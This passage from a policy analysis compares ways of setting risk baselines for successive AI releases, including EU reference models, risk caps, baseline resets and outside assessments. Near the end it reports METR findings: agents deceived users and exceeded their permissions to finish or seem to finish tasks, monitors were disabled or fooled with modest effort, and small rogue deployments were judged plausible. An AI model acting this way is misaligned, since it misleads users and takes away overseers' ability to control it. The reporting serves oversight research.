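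That correction affects any comparison between the two reports. The biological risk rose from very low to low if compared with the rating published in February, but didn't change if compared with the corrected rating. The corrected rating is probably more accurate, but a reader who saw only that one wouldn't know that the company had underestimated its own risk. Developers who report changes over time should therefore keep the original figures alongside the corrected ones.

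Williams and Freund object that this system still depends largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The trust can request an outside review of any Risk Report but had not done so for the August report.

### Comparing a model with one that has already passed

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows a developer to use an approved model as a baseline. Companies sign the code voluntarily. For each type of risk, a "safe reference model" must meet three conditions:

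- It was on the market before the code's safety chapter came out, or it has gone through the code's full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for others if the developer has all the necessary information, including the weights.
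- There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different ways for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error, and it must have no known differences from the reference model that could be expected to increase the risk. The developer can then skip some steps for that risk, such as independent external evaluation. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or go back to the full requirements.

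Each release in the ten-release series is more dangerous than the one before, so none would qualify for the shorter route and all would need a full assessment. If developers judged risks acceptable up to a 1-point rise, the assessments would stop release 4. A later model that only matched release 3 could use the shorter route. Meta's "uniquely enable" wording, by contrast, excuses a model that matches an earlier one, however dangerous the earlier one is.

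Requiring a newer reference model to go through the full process also limits drift. Suppose each release adds 0.3 points of risk and the benchmarks can't detect differences smaller than 0.5 points. Release 1 would look as safe as a reference model from the fixed date and could take the shorter route. Release 2 would be 0.6 points above that reference and would need a full assessment. If release 1 could become the reference after taking the shorter route, release 2 would look as safe as its reference, and so would every later release.

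The starting point is weak because models already on the market in July 2025 don't need to have gone through the full process, so a developer could start from one whose risks nobody had properly assessed. Developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If those criteria loosen over time, a more dangerous model can pass a full assessment and become a reference model.

### Dividing a cap on total risk

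A cap limits the total rise since a fixed date, however many releases there are. The Clean Air Act's increments limit pollution this way. Under a 1-point cap, releases 1 to 3 would use 0.9 points, and release 4 could add only 0.1 unless someone reduced the risk elsewhere by 0.2. In the standard process Koessler and colleagues describe, a company above a risk threshold adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. With a shared cap, it could also pay another developer to strengthen its own safeguards.

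If attackers use the most capable model available, nobody has to divide the cap among developers. Every developer could release models up to the level of release 3, because a second model with the same strengths and weaknesses wouldn't help attackers much. For loss of control, each system adds its own risk, so someone would have to decide how much each developer may add.

Equal shares might not work, because four developers would get 0.25 points each and every release adds 0.3. None could release anything, although the cap has room for three releases. Allocating room first come, first served would allow those three but reward speed, and one fast developer could use the whole cap. A regulator could instead auction the room, which would give developers a reason to make their models safer, since safer models would need less room. But the richest companies could outbid the most careful ones.

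Open-weight models would use up their part of the cap permanently, whereas a developer could withdraw a closed model and free some room.

Another problem is that some developers may not accept the cap. If it counts everyone's models and outsiders add 0.9 points, the participants have 0.1 points left between them. If it counts only the participants' models, the industry total can go far above 1 point. Either way, someone would have to measure how risk builds up across the whole industry, which Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem.

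The estimates themselves are the greatest difficulty. Mowshowitz gives the figures behind Anthropic's August assessment of novel biological weapons:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One possible attacker tries to make the weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses the weapon, or it escapes, within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three happen | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

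Anthropic's overall estimate ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten possible attackers. If a regulator set the cap at 1 in 1,000 per decade, the low estimate would be a twentieth of the cap and the high estimate twenty times the cap. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, which would widen the range.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises developers to leave a margin of safety when they set thresholds. With a margin of 0.2 points, the 1-point cap would trip at release 3 instead of release 4. This allows for modest errors, but no practical margin can allow for estimates that differ by a factor of 400. Agreeing on the cap would also be hard. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in a November 2025 update on safeguards and risk management, noted that there were no clear methods for defining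 acceptable levels of risk.

A cap on capability would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's High threshold for biology works roughly like this, since it compares every model with the tools of 2021 and doesn't require an estimate of how many people want to make a weapon. But it limits what one model can do before it needs stronger safeguards, not the total risk.

### Resetting the baseline on a schedule

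A developer could keep a baseline fixed for a set period and then move it to the present. This would keep the comparison realistic, and volunteers for experiments wouldn't have to work with very old tools. The protection it offers depends on how many releases fit between resets:

| Baseline resets after | Releases that trip a 1-point limit |
|---|---|
| Every release | None |
| Every 3 releases | None |
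| Every 4 releases | 4 and 8 |
| Every 5 releases | 4, 5, 9 and 10 |
| Never | 4 to 10 |

If the baseline is reset after every three releases, the rise from the baseline never exceeds 0.9 points, so the test is no better than a rolling one. If each release added only 0.1 points, the rise would never exceed the limit even with a reset after every ten releases. Resetting after every release is the "slippery slope" that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns about.

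Anthropic's policy resets the baseline for safeguards in this way. The company promises to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or disclose noteworthy changes, and to try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. Each new report describes the current practices, so the baseline resets every few months. Small changes could add up across reports, although readers could detect this by comparing the latest report with the first.

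Three rules could make resets safer. The simplest is to carry forward the part of the limit that earlier releases have used. After release 3, for example, 0.9 points would count as used and release 4 would exceed the limit, as in a fixed test. Evaluators could then use newer tools in their experiments without giving developers a new allowance, although errors from separate studies would accumulate.

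Another rule is to update the baseline only for changes unrelated to AI. If more hacking by foreign governments raises the risk from 1% to 1.8%, evaluators would use 1.8% as the new baseline. This answers the Frontier Model Forum's objection that a fixed date doesn't account for changing threats. But evaluators would need to separate AI's effect on risk from other causes, which is difficult when the same governments also use AI.

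Alternatively, the baseline could move only to a safer level, much as drug companies usually replace a comparator only with a better drug. In the ten-release series, the baseline would never move because every release adds risk.

All three rules depend on who applies them. A developer has the strongest reason to ask for a reset just before a model crosses a threshold. In the series, moving the baseline to release 3 would cut the measured rise at release 4 from 1.2 points to 0.3. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He argues that they should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule, especially in response to an imminent release. If companies set the dates and conditions for resets years in advance, they would have less opportunity to reset the baseline to get a model under a threshold.

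### A shared minimum for safeguards

Companies could also agree on a minimum level of safeguards that would apply whatever their rivals released, and that could be raised but not lowered. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the safeguards in current use across the industry, but that minimum could fall if companies weakened their protections.

If the minimum halved the risk that each release adds, to 0.15 points, the fixed test would trip at release 7, when the total rise reaches 1.05 points, instead of at release 4. Society would have three more releases' worth of time, but the total would keep rising. To keep the total below the limit, companies would have to strengthen the minimum as models became more capable.

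A detailed list of required safeguards could soon be out of date. Anthropic used to specify controls for future levels of capability but now considers this "overly rigid". It recommends that developers instead make a strong argument that their models won't significantly increase the chance of catastrophe. This is more flexible, but Anthropic admits that companies may disagree about what counts as good evidence. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. In the meantime, auditors or standards bodies could do this voluntarily.

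Without a law, the minimum will probably be close to what the least careful participating company already does, because that company can refuse anything stricter. Excluding it would allow a higher minimum, but then no minimum would apply to its models.

### Letting outsiders assess several companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of a different approach, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission.

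METR found that when results were easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived users or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

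A METR researcher also spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

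METR considers repeated assessments of whole companies much more promising for this kind of risk than testing each model at its public release. Tests run only before a release would miss internal models such as Model 2, which the August Risk Report disclosed and which Anthropic had no plans to release.

Periodic assessments can find problems late, however. If the ten releases came out monthly and METR assessed the total every six months, it would first find the problem at release 6, when the rise would be 1.8 points and two releases would have come out since the fixed test tripped.

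The first assessment can also become a fixed baseline. METR could compare its next results with those from early 2026 and with the most recent ones, as long as it kept using some of the same tasks. This will get harder as the tasks become too easy for the best models.

The trial covered only one kind of danger at four companies over one month. Its conclusions describe what agents could do but don't give a probability, so nobody could subtract a baseline from the result and compare the difference with a 1-point limit. The trial also left out other developers, such as DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are available to everyone.

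Outside assessors can influence what companies publish. After METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research, it published a second version of its review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. But METR depends on companies for access. In the four-company trial, it reported that companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. Anthropic redacted much more of METR's November assessment of the company's research speed.
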